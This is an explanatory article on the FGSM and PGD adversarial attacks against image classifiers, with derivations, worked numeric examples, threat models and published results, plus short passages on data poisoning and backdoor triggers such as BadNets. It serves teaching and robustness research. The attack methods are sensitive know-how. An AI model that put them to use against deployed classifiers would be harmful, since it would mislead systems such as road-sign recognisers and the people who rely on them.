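# FGSM and PGD: the first attacks on image classifiers, and why AI security courses begin with them

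## What does it mean to attack an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". Attacking it means deliberately making it return a wrong label. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) are two standard ways to do this. Both use calculations on the classifier to decide how to change the picture slightly, and a person looking at an altered picture of a stop sign still sees a stop sign. The altered picture is an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. Researchers use FGSM and PGD to test classifiers and to train ones that are harder to fool, and lecturers use them to teach AI security.

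### From pixels to a loss

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard collection of small test images, measures 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 brightness values. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so even a small photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Image files commonly store each value as an 8-bit whole number from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the maximum). Programmers usually divide the values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1.

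The classifier turns this list into a label. *ML/AI Security* (2025), a set of lecture slides from Berkeley's computer security course, CS 161, introduces a neural network as "just a function". The function contains many adjustable constants, called weights, whose values are set during training. Given an image, it computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the label.

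Logits can be any size, so a further step called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. If the logits are z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose a road-sign classifier has three classes, and for a photograph of a stop sign it computes logits of 4 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit" and 1 for "yield". Softmax gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The cross-entropy loss then measures how wrong this is, as the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class: −ln 0.844, or about 0.17. A perfect answer would have a loss of 0. An attacker who alters the photograph until the logits are 2.5, 3 and 1 has pushed the probability of "stop" down to 0.348 and the loss up to about 1.05, and the label is now "speed limit". (The loss can also rise without the label changing, so a high loss is a means to the attacker's end and not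 the end itself.)

### Two gradients of one loss

Training and attacking use the same loss but adjust different numbers. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, the notes to a lecture at MIT, set the two problems next to each other. With θ for the weights, x for the image, y for its true label and δ for a change to the image, they are:

- training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y), over many images;
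- attack: hold θ fixed and choose δ to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y), for one image.

Training a classifier and attacking it with FGSM or PGD both rely on gradients. A gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each adjustable number increases. The gradient used in training has one entry per weight, while the input gradient has one entry per pixel value and is computed with the weights held fixed. The input gradient therefore has the same shape as the image, and it shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to make the classifier do worse.

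The difference is easiest to see in a simple classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … The slope of s with respect to the weight w₁ is the pixel value x₁, and its slope with respect to x₁ is w₁. In a deep network the expressions are longer, but backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the training gradient by working backwards from the loss through the layers, can continue to the pixels. Anyone who can train a network therefore already has the main tool for attacking it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the paper that introduced FGSM, that backpropagation computes the input gradient efficiently.

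### How much change is a small change?

An attacker with no limits has a trivial job. Replace the photograph of a stop sign with a photograph of a speed-limit sign and the label changes, but nobody has fooled anything. The attack is interesting only if the change δ is small, and "small" needs a measure. Two are common:

- The L∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single pixel value.
- The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance: square every change, add up the squares, take the root.

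The L∞ and L2 norms can give different answers about which of two changes is larger. Shifting all 784 values of an MNIST digit by 0.1 produces a change with an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning a single pixel from black to white produces a change with a norm of 1 under both. The faint change to the whole image is therefore smaller than the one-pixel change under L∞ but larger under L2.

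The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest value of the chosen norm that the attacker may use. Under L∞, each pixel value may move up or down independently by at most ε. The result must also remain a valid image, with values between 0 and 1. The CS 161 slides, in which an attack gets a school bus classified as a "humming bird", instead add the squared size of δ to the quantity that the attacker minimises, which discourages large changes without forbidding them.

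The size of a budget depends on the scale used for pixel values. A change of 8 on the 0–255 scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the 0–1 scale, and papers use both forms. Confusing them has large effects: a budget of 8 in code that expects values from 0 to 1 allows any image, while a budget of 0.031 on the 0–255 scale allows only a small fraction of one brightness level. Some networks use yet another scale internally. Goodfellow and colleagues report a demonstration with ε = 0.007 and explain that this matches the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network converts the pixels. On the 0–1 scale, 0.007 would be nearly two steps, because the smallest step is 1/255, or about 0.004.

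Norms are also only a rough measure of what people notice. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel changes many of its values considerably, though nobody would see a different picture. Mądry and colleagues therefore treat the set of permitted changes as a choice that depends on the application, and list small rotations and shifts among the alternatives to a norm. The L∞ budget is reasonable to use because it is convenient for mathematics and for comparing results, but that convenience doesn't show that it describes real attackers.

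### Threat models

A budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the first decade or so of research on attacks against machine learning, organises threat models under these three headings: goal, knowledge and capability.

Goals are either untargeted or targeted. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do, and the attacker raises the loss for the true label. In a targeted attack only one particular wrong label counts, say "speed limit", and the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead. (Readers of older security papers should watch the vocabulary here. Biggio and Roli use "targeted" for attacks aimed at particular inputs or users, and have the separate term "error-specific" for a chosen wrong label.)

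Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker can read its weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. FGSM and PGD need the input gradient, so in their basic form they are white-box attacks. This is a strong assumption. The main reason for making it, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025), is to test a system and any proposed defence against the worst case. Black-box attackers are more realistic. They can train a substitute model, attack that, and hope that the adversarial example also works on the real one. Success on a model other than the one the example was made for is called transfer. Biggio and Roli add that every attacker knows something about the target. For example, someone who attacks an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and that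 its training images showed animals.

The main families of attack differ mainly in what the attacker can change. FGSM and PGD are evasion attacks, which change the input to a finished model but not the model itself. Data poisoning changes the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger.

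An evasion attack might target a company's road-sign classifier that works correctly and was trained without tampering. The attacker obtains a photograph of a stop sign, computes a small change to its pixels, and submits the result. The classifier labels it "speed limit", but still labels every other photograph of a stop sign correctly. Evasion can also work on physical objects. NIST describes work in which researchers caused a classifier to misread real road signs by putting black and white stickers on them.

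In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, before the model is trained. For example, he adds photographs of stop signs labeled "speed limit" to the training set. If the company unknowingly trains on enough of them, the classifier gets unaltered stop signs wrong. NIST calls this label flipping and notes that it may take a large share of mislabeled examples to degrade a model's overall performance. Routine accuracy tests also tend to reveal the attack.

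A backdoor gets past those tests. The attacker adds a small sticker to some of the training photographs of stop signs and labels only those photographs "speed limit". The model learns to treat the sticker as a cue for that label. It still labels clean stop signs correctly, so the company's checks find nothing, and the error appears when someone puts the sticker on a real sign. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this with a street-sign classifier. The attacker has to act both during training and when the model is in use. NIST classes such backdoors as a kind of poisoning, and describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

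A sticker on a stop sign could be an evasion attack or the trigger for a backdoor, and nobody could tell which by looking at it. An evasion attacker has to find a pattern that fools the model as it stands, while an attacker who has planted a backdoor can choose almost any pattern, because the model has already learned to respond to it.

### How researchers found adversarial examples

The phenomenon is older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace it to 2004, when researchers showed that spammers could defeat linear spam filters by changing a few words in a message, starting with those the filter weighted most heavily. For some years afterwards, it seemed plausible that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. One group reported that its most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. But that strategy was suited to linear classifiers, so the result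 was weak evidence that the detector could withstand a better attack.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes a better attack. It uses the gradient of the score that separates malicious from harmless inputs to push a malicious input towards "harmless", up to a fixed maximum distance from the original. To show the method visually, Biggio and colleagues first tried it on MNIST, against a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s. After a total change of at most 5,000 brightness levels, an average of about six per pixel, the classifier labelled a "3" as a "7", although the image looked only faintly like a 7.

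Biggio and colleagues were mainly interested in malware. It is hard to remove content from a PDF without breaking the file, so they let the attacker only add content, which the detector counted as keywords. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get malicious files past a linear detector almost every time. An attacker who could not see the detector, and who trained a substitute on just 100 files, did only slightly worse. Neural networks at first looked much more robust because their output was so flat in places that the gradient nearly vanished and the search stalled. When the researchers added a term that drew the file towards known harmless ones, the search found files that evaded the neural networks too.

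Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reached much the same result in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) without thinking about attackers. By Biggio and Roli's account, they wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a different class. They expected the object or its background to change, but the altered image looked the same as the original. They named these inputs "adversarial examples".

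Their search was targeted and used the L2 norm. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they wanted the smallest change r that made the network label x + r as l, with all pixel values still between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they instead minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l), where the constant c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. They used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss surface from recent gradients, and also had to search over values of c. The search was slow, but it succeeded on every image they tried. They made AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, label assorted photographs "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two levels out of 255. Random noise was much less effective. On MNIST, a classifier was still right about half the time when noise had made the digits barely readable.

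Szegedy and colleagues also reported that the examples fooled other networks, including networks trained on different data, a finding that did much to make the subject famous. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. They then made adversarial examples with the smallest distortion that fooled one network and tested them on others. The error rate was 26.2% on a differently built network trained on the same half, but only 5.9% on a network trained on the other half, which already got 2.1% of clean test images wrong. Transfer was much stronger with larger distortions. When they enlarged the same changes by more than half, the two error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of the same size produced error rates below 3%.

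The two 2013 papers posed the problem differently. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that causes an error. Biggio and colleagues limited the size of the change and looked for the worst error possible within that limit. Biggio and Roli consider this the better test of security, since an attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works. FGSM and PGD take this second approach. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried training on adversarial examples, but each example took a full run of the optimiser, so Goodfellow and colleagues judged the idea impractical. Their own method, FGSM, introduced in 2014, needed only one gradient per example.

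## How does FGSM change an image, and why does one step suffice?

FGSM needs only one gradient because it treats the loss as a linear function of the pixels. The attacker wants the change δ, within the budget, that raises the loss most. Finding it exactly is hard for a deep network, because the loss curves in complicated ways as the pixels change. Under the linear approximation, a few lines of algebra give the best change, which the attacker then tries on the real network.

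### Deriving the formula

Write g for the input gradient at the original image, so that gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to pixel value i. If that value alone changes by a small amount δᵢ, the loss changes by about gᵢδᵢ. If all n values change, the effects approximately add up:

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

This is the first-order Taylor expansion of the loss. The attacker can't alter loss(x), so the task is to make the remaining sum as large as possible. An L∞ budget lets each δᵢ range from −ε to ε independently, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. The sign function, which returns +1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative ones and 0 for zero, covers both cases:

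δ = ε·sign(g), and so x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y)).

This step is FGSM. Under the straight-line approximation, it raises the loss by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|), or ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the L1 norm of g, the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

The formula uses only the sign of each slope, not its steepness. *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Southern California (Jia, 2024), gives the example of a gradient of (1.2, −2.8, 0, 2.3), which produces the change (ε, −ε, 0, ε). The first two pixels move equally far, although the second has more than twice the effect. An L∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so holding one back doesn't let another move further. The attacker therefore moves every pixel as far as possible wherever it helps at all.

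Taking signs also makes the length of the step independent of the size of the gradient. This matters because the loss is nearly flat around an image that the classifier labels correctly and with high confidence, so the gradient there is close to zero. (The formula for FGSM printed by Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, leaves out the sign function. Anyone who implemented it as printed would hardly change such an image.)

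### The same argument with a different norm

An L2 budget is a shared allowance, because the squares of all the changes together may add up to at most ε². Here it pays to spend more on the steeper slopes. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the sum g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ is never larger than ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, and that the two are equal when δ points in the same direction as g. The best change is therefore the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε:

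δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂,

with a predicted rise in the loss of ε‖g‖₂. Chan (2020), in *Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, a lecture at Purdue University, derives the two versions side by side and calls both FGSM, although the original method is the one with the sign.

Both are cases of a single formula. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, solved the straight-line problem for a general Lp norm, which raises each change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. Their answer is

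δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ)·(|gᵢ| / ‖g‖q)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

When p is 2, the exponent is 1 and the changes are proportional to the slopes. As p approaches infinity, the exponent approaches 0 and the changes come to depend only on the signs of the slopes. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and the whole budget goes to the pixel with the steepest slope. FGSM therefore uses the sign because it measures changes by the L∞ norm, and an attacker whose budget is measured by another norm should take a different step.

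### Targets, clipping and the full procedure

In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the chosen wrong label t and moves against it:

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, t)).

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes targeted FGSM as a single step of gradient descent on the loss for the target label. The targeted and untargeted steps differ when there are many classes, but with only two they are identical, because making one label less likely makes the other more likely. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is commonly used with 1,000 labels, many of them closely related. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) points out that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only swap one breed of sled dog for another. Targeting the label that the classifier considers least likely leads to more serious mistakes, such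 as labelling a dog as an airplane. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses the least likely label for one-step attacks, with a randomly chosen label as an alternative.

The step can also push a pixel outside the valid range of 0 to 1. For example, 0.95 plus 0.1 is 1.05, so the attacker clips it to 1. Clipping never breaks the budget, because it only moves a value back towards the original. The derivation also still holds, because the valid range only shortens the interval within which some pixels may move, and moving each pixel as far as possible is still best. But clipping can weaken the attack considerably on MNIST digits, where most pixels are close to 0 or 1, because the attacker can't darken a black pixel or brighten a white one.

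The whole attack has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on the image x and compute the loss for the true label y.
2. Backpropagate the loss to the pixels to get the input gradient g.
3. Replace every entry of g by its sign.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to x. (For a targeted attack, use the label t in the first step and subtract here.)
5. Clip every value to the valid range.

Running the classifier again on the altered image shows whether the label has changed. Saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds its pixel values, and Papernot and colleagues note that some changes that fool a model through 32-bit inputs are too small for an 8-bit image to record.

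### A worked example with four pixels

Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers. It computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where b is a constant, and converts it into a probability of class 1 with the formula 1/(1 + exp(−s)). It predicts class 1 when s is positive and class 0 when s is negative.

Suppose an image has four pixels, all with value 0.5, and the true class is 1. The weights are (2, −1, 3, −2) and b is 0. The score is 1.0 − 0.5 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 1.0, so the classifier correctly predicts class 1, but with a probability of only 0.73. The loss is 0.31.

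For true class 1, the slope of the loss with respect to the score is the probability minus 1, or −0.27. The slope with respect to each pixel is −0.27 times that pixel's weight. With ε = 0.2, FGSM does the following:

| Pixel | Weight | Original value | Slope of the loss | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.54 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.27 | +0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.81 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
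| 4 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.54 | +0.2 | 0.7 |

The new score is 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.9 − 1.4 = −0.6. The probability of class 1 falls to 0.35, the loss rises to 1.04, and the predicted label is now wrong.

No other change within the budget could have raised the loss more. The loss depends on the image only through the score and always rises as the score falls, so the attacker needs the lowest possible score. Because the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, choosing the best change for each pixel separately gives the exact minimum. The lowest score within the budget is 1.0 − 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = −0.6, which FGSM reaches. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore describe FGSM as exact for logistic regression, and Jia sets the proof for linear models as homework.

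The loss is curved even in this example. It rises to 1.04, not the 0.74 given by the straight-line approximation. FGSM is still exact because the attacker needs only the signs of the slopes, which are the same everywhere in the box of permitted images. Recomputing the gradient halfway would give different numbers with the same signs, so extra steps would gain nothing.

The example also gives the smallest budget that works. Each unit of ε lowers the score by 8, the sum of the absolute weights, so a score of 1.0 reaches zero at ε = 1.0/8 = 0.125, and any larger budget changes the label. Szegedy and colleagues asked for the smallest change that causes an error, and Chan derives the same expression as the answer.

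The FGSM change has a Euclidean (L2) length of 0.4. The best change of that length for the attacker is about (−0.19, 0.09, −0.28, 0.19), which lowers the score slightly further, to −0.70. But it changes the third pixel by 0.28, which exceeds the L∞ budget of 0.2.

With more than two classes, FGSM is no longer guaranteed to be exact, even when every logit is a weighted sum of the pixels. The gradient mixes the weights of all the classes in proportions that depend on their current probabilities, which shift as the image changes. In a deep network, the weighted sum that approximates each logit also changes with the image. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that, for small steps, the sign step achieves the highest possible loss under the L∞ norm up to an error of order ε², as does the rescaled gradient under L2. Halving the budget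 therefore cuts the error to roughly a quarter. In the four-pixel example, the gap between the predicted and actual loss similarly falls from 0.29 at ε = 0.2 to 0.07 at ε = 0.1. The guarantee doesn't specify how small ε must be for a particular network, so it can't by itself establish that FGSM works at the budgets people use.

### Why tiny changes add up

The four-pixel attack had to change each pixel by a fifth of the full brightness range, which anyone would notice. Real images have many more pixels, so a much smaller change to each one can have the same effect.

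Take a weighted sum over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour photograph, in which every weight has a size of 0.001 and the signs are mixed. With ε = 0.007, each pixel value shifts the score by at most 0.000007. FGSM makes all of these shifts point the same way, so the total is

150,528 × 0.001 × 0.007 ≈ 1.05.

A score of 1.0 would fall just below zero, changing the label. The budget here is almost 30 times smaller than in the four-pixel example and the weights are at least 1,000 times smaller, yet the score moves about two-thirds as far. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that the score moves by εmn, where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of the weights. The effect on the score therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

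Random noise of the same strength does almost nothing. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 0.007. The individual shifts are as large as before, but about half of them raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The typical size of what is left, measured by the standard deviation, grows with the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × 0.001 × 0.007 ≈ 388 × 0.000007 ≈ 0.003.

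FGSM therefore moves this score √150,528, or about 388, times as far as typical noise. For noise to have the same typical effect, each value would have to move by about 2.7, more than twice the range from black to white. For an MNIST digit, with 784 values, the ratio is 28. When the weights differ in size, the ratio is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is at most √n. In the four-pixel example it is 1.9, and noise has a real chance of succeeding because two of the 16 ways to move four pixels up or down by 0.2 change the label.

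This arithmetic uses a weighted sum with weights chosen for illustration, and it assumes that weights don't shrink as images get larger. Researchers disagree about whether it explains the behaviour of real networks. It does explain why a classifier's resistance to noise is a poor measure of its resistance to attack.

### The original results

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on several classifiers. The closest to the four-pixel example was a logistic regression that told MNIST 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25. The attack used a pattern of signs that looked nothing like either digit. The pattern was the same for every 3 and reversed for every 7, because the model applies the same weights to every image.

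The other MNIST tests used all ten digits, again with ε = 0.25. A softmax classifier, a linear model with a single layer of weighted sums, mislabelled 99.9% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, a neural network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, mislabelled fewer, 89.4%, but with a higher average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network mislabelled 87.15% of the altered images at ε = 0.1 and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

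On MNIST, an ε of 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 brightness levels, and the change is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that MNIST pixels essentially record "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should tolerate moderate shades of grey, and that people can still read the altered digits easily. That is a fair argument for MNIST, but it would not apply to photographs. The CIFAR-10 budget is hard to compare with others because they preprocessed the images to have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 is not a tenth of the brightness range.

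In the best-known example, GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 58% confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, on the network's input scale, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99% confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a person. The network labelled the sign pattern alone "nematode" with 8% confidence, so the attack did not work by overlaying a faint picture of a gibbon. This example is good evidence that an invisible change can be enough to fool a classifier, but one picture can't show how often that happens. The MNIST figures cover a whole test set, but the changes to those images are visible.

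### A result anyone can reproduce

The networks from 2014 are mainly of historical interest. An easier way to see FGSM at work is the official tutorial for PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks. Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, provides the complete code, a trained MNIST classifier to download and the printed results. The classifier is a small convolutional network, and the attack covers all 10,000 test images at each budget. The current version, from January 2025, prints these figures:

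| ε (scale 0–1) | Brightness levels (out of 255) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.73% |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 96.30% |
| 0.10 | 25.5 | 90.59% |
| 0.15 | 38.3 | 77.93% |
| 0.20 | 51.0 | 55.79% |
| 0.25 | 63.8 | 32.54% |
| 0.30 | 76.5 | 16.54% |

The first 0.05 costs the classifier only about 2 percentage points, while the step from 0.15 to 0.20 costs 22. Most digits start well inside the region of their correct label, so small budgets rarely carry them out of it. Inkawhich describes the changes as starting to become evident at 0.15 and quite evident at 0.3, with every digit still recognisable to a person. (His text also has accuracy reaching the level of random guessing between 0.25 and 0.3. With ten classes that would be 10%, and the printed figures don't get that low.)

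At ε = 0.25, this network gets 67% of the images wrong, compared with 89.4% for the maxout network of 2014. This doesn't show that modern networks are safer, because the two networks differ in design and training, and Inkawhich clips the altered images, while the formula in the original paper has no clipping step.

The network expects normalised pixels, so the program first subtracts 0.1307 from each value and divides by 0.3081. Inkawhich's code undoes this before adding ε, then normalises the result again. A student could easily skip that conversion and add 0.25 directly to the normalised values, which would change the actual brightness by only 0.077 and make the classifier seem much more robust than it is. The gradient needs no conversion, because dividing every pixel by the same positive number does not change the gradient's signs.

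### When one step is not enough

The limits of the straight-line approximation are clearer on ImageNet than on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, with the one-step method aimed at the least likely label. Accuracy fell from 78.4% on clean images to 30.8% when each pixel value could change by up to 2 levels out of 255, which is hard to see. At 4 levels, accuracy fell only slightly further, to 27.2%. It stayed there at 8 levels and rose to 29.5% at 16. The error rate under untargeted FGSM also changed little, staying between 63% and 69% for all budgets from 2 to 32 levels.

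The gradient describes the loss only near the original image. If the loss were linear, a step eight times as long would raise it eight times as much, but further from the image some slopes have changed sign, and a pixel that FGSM moves the full distance may end up helping the classifier. Mądry and colleagues warn that FGSM depends on local information about the loss being a good guide to the whole neighbourhood, and they strongly discourage relying on it for attack or defence.

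FGSM also tests only one of the images that the budget permits. Apart from clipping and the occasional slope of zero, it moves every pixel by exactly ε, so it lands on a corner of the box. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) lists this as the method's main limitation, since a better adversarial example may lie elsewhere in the box. One successful step is enough to prove that a classifier can be fooled. But on ImageNet, FGSM left more than a quarter of the images correctly labelled, and an attacker who takes several steps and recomputes the gradient between them can fool the classifier on most of those too.

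## What does PGD add to FGSM?

FGSM uses one gradient for the whole step, even if some of the slopes change sign along the way. An attacker can reduce this problem by taking a small step, recomputing the gradient at the new image, and repeating. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* introduced this attack in 2016 as the basic iterative method, and projected gradient descent (PGD) is a more general version of it.

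The basic iterative method moves every pixel value by one brightness level out of 255 at each step, in the direction given by the sign of the current gradient. After each step, the attacker clips any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the valid range. The number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, so an ε of 8 levels gets 10 steps and an ε of 16 gets 20. This heuristic allows enough steps to change a pixel by the full ε, with a few to spare, without requiring too much computation.

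The gain is clearest for attacks aimed at the least likely label. At a budget of 8 levels, a single step towards that label reduced Inception v3's accuracy to 27.2%, while Kurakin and colleagues reduced it to 1.8% by repeating smaller steps. Larger budgets also became useful again, with accuracy falling from 23.3% at 2 levels to 0.7% at 16. Repeating the untargeted step helped much less and left 26.4% of the images correctly labelled at 8 levels, so iteration alone doesn't guarantee a strong attack.

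### A worked example with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the attacker may change them by u and v, each between −1 and 1 in some convenient unit. Suppose also that the loss is

loss = u + 0.2v − uv.

The slope with respect to u is 1 − v, and the slope with respect to v is 0.2 − u. At the original image both changes are 0, so the slopes are 1 and 0.2. Both are positive, so FGSM raises both pixels by the full budget and lands on (1, 1). The straight-line approximation predicts a loss of 1.2 there, but the actual loss is only 0.2, because the term −uv subtracts 1. Raising v increases the loss only while u is below 0.2, and FGSM raises u to 1.

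An attacker who takes sign steps of 0.25 and clips after each one gets a very different result:

| Step | Starting point (u, v) | Slopes | New point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 1, 0.2 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.2375 |
| 2 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.75, −0.05 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0) | 1, −0.3 | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.8875 |
| 4 | (0.75, −0.25) | 1.25, −0.55 | (1, −0.5) | 1.4 |
| 5 | (1, −0.5) | 1.5, −0.8 | (1, −0.75) | 1.6 |
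| 6 | (1, −0.75) | 1.75, −0.8 | (1, −1) | 1.8 |

The first step uses a quarter of the budget and already gives a higher loss than FGSM. It moves u past 0.2, which makes the slope for v negative, so the attack begins to decrease v. In steps 5 and 6, each update moves u to 1.25 and clipping brings it back to 1. Meanwhile v continues to fall until step 6, and a seventh step would change neither value.

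The loss of 1.8 is the highest in the box. With either pixel held fixed, the loss changes linearly with the other, so the maximum must be at a corner. The other three corners have losses of 0.2, 0.2 and −2.2.

The improvement here comes from recomputing the gradient, and small steps are not essential. An attacker who takes steps of 1 first reaches (1, 1), recomputes the gradient there, and finds that v should decrease. The next two steps go to (1, 0) and then (1, −1), the maximum.

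### From the basic iterative method to PGD

PGD became the standard attack through the work of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Its update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xₜ, y))),

where xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which replaces an image outside the permitted region with the nearest one inside it. The gradient must come from the current image xₜ. The formula printed in the paper has the original image x in that place, which must be a slip. Taken literally, it would make every step go in the same direction, and the attack would end on the same corner as FGSM. Vérine and Delattre (2025), in *Projet IA*, a set of slides for a course at Université Paris Dauphine, print the update with the current image.

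Under an L∞ budget, projection is the clipping in the basic iterative method. If a pixel value has moved more than ε from the original, the attacker moves it back to the nearest value within ε. Under an L2 budget, if the length of the whole change, ‖δ‖₂, is larger than ε, the attacker multiplies every entry by ε/‖δ‖₂, which shortens the change to length ε and keeps its direction. For example, a change of (3, 4) has a length of 5. With a budget of 2.5, the L2 projection gives (1.5, 2), while the L∞ projection gives (2.5, 2.5), which points in a different direction. In both cases the attacker also clips to the valid range of pixel values, as in FGSM.

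The L2 version of PGD steps along the gradient itself instead of its signs. Vérine and Delattre multiply the raw gradient by a step size, so the first steps can be tiny if the gradient is close to zero. The attacker can avoid this by rescaling the gradient to a fixed length, as in the L2 version of FGSM. Mądry and colleagues give a similar reason for using signs under L∞, which is that signs make the step size easier to choose.

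They also start from a random point in the box, whereas the basic iterative method starts from the original image. The starting point can decide the outcome. In the two-pixel example, suppose a run starts at (−0.9, 0.8). Both slopes are positive, so the first step leads to (−0.65, 1) after clipping. There the slope for u is zero and the slope for v points out of the box, so the run is stuck at a loss of 0.2. A run from another starting point may still reach 1.8. Attackers therefore often use restarts, running PGD several times from different random points and counting the attack as a success if any run changes the label. On an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist PGD, going from one run to 20 lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%.

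The word "descent" in PGD's name is confusing, because the attack raises the loss. It comes from optimisation, where the convention is to minimise, and Mądry and colleagues describe the method as projected gradient descent on the negative of the loss. In *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, Deng, He and colleagues (2020) call the procedure projected gradient ascent until they put a minus sign in front of the loss, and descent afterwards. In a targeted attack, "descent" fits without a change of sign, because the attacker lowers the loss for the chosen label.

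### Choosing the steps

Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 for a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, and 7 steps of 2 brightness levels for a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10. The steps add up to 0.4 on MNIST and 14 levels on CIFAR-10, more than the budget in both cases. Starting from the original image, a CIFAR-10 pixel can reach the edge of its interval in four steps, which leaves three steps in which it can change direction.

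A random start reduces the margin, because a pixel may start on the wrong side of its original value. A CIFAR-10 pixel that starts at −8 can only reach +6. On MNIST, a pixel that starts at −0.3 can only reach +0.1, and if the best value for every pixel is at an edge, about a third of the pixels start too far away to reach it. More steps fix this, but each step requires another gradient computation. A test with 40 steps and 20 restarts needs 800 gradients per image, while FGSM needs one.

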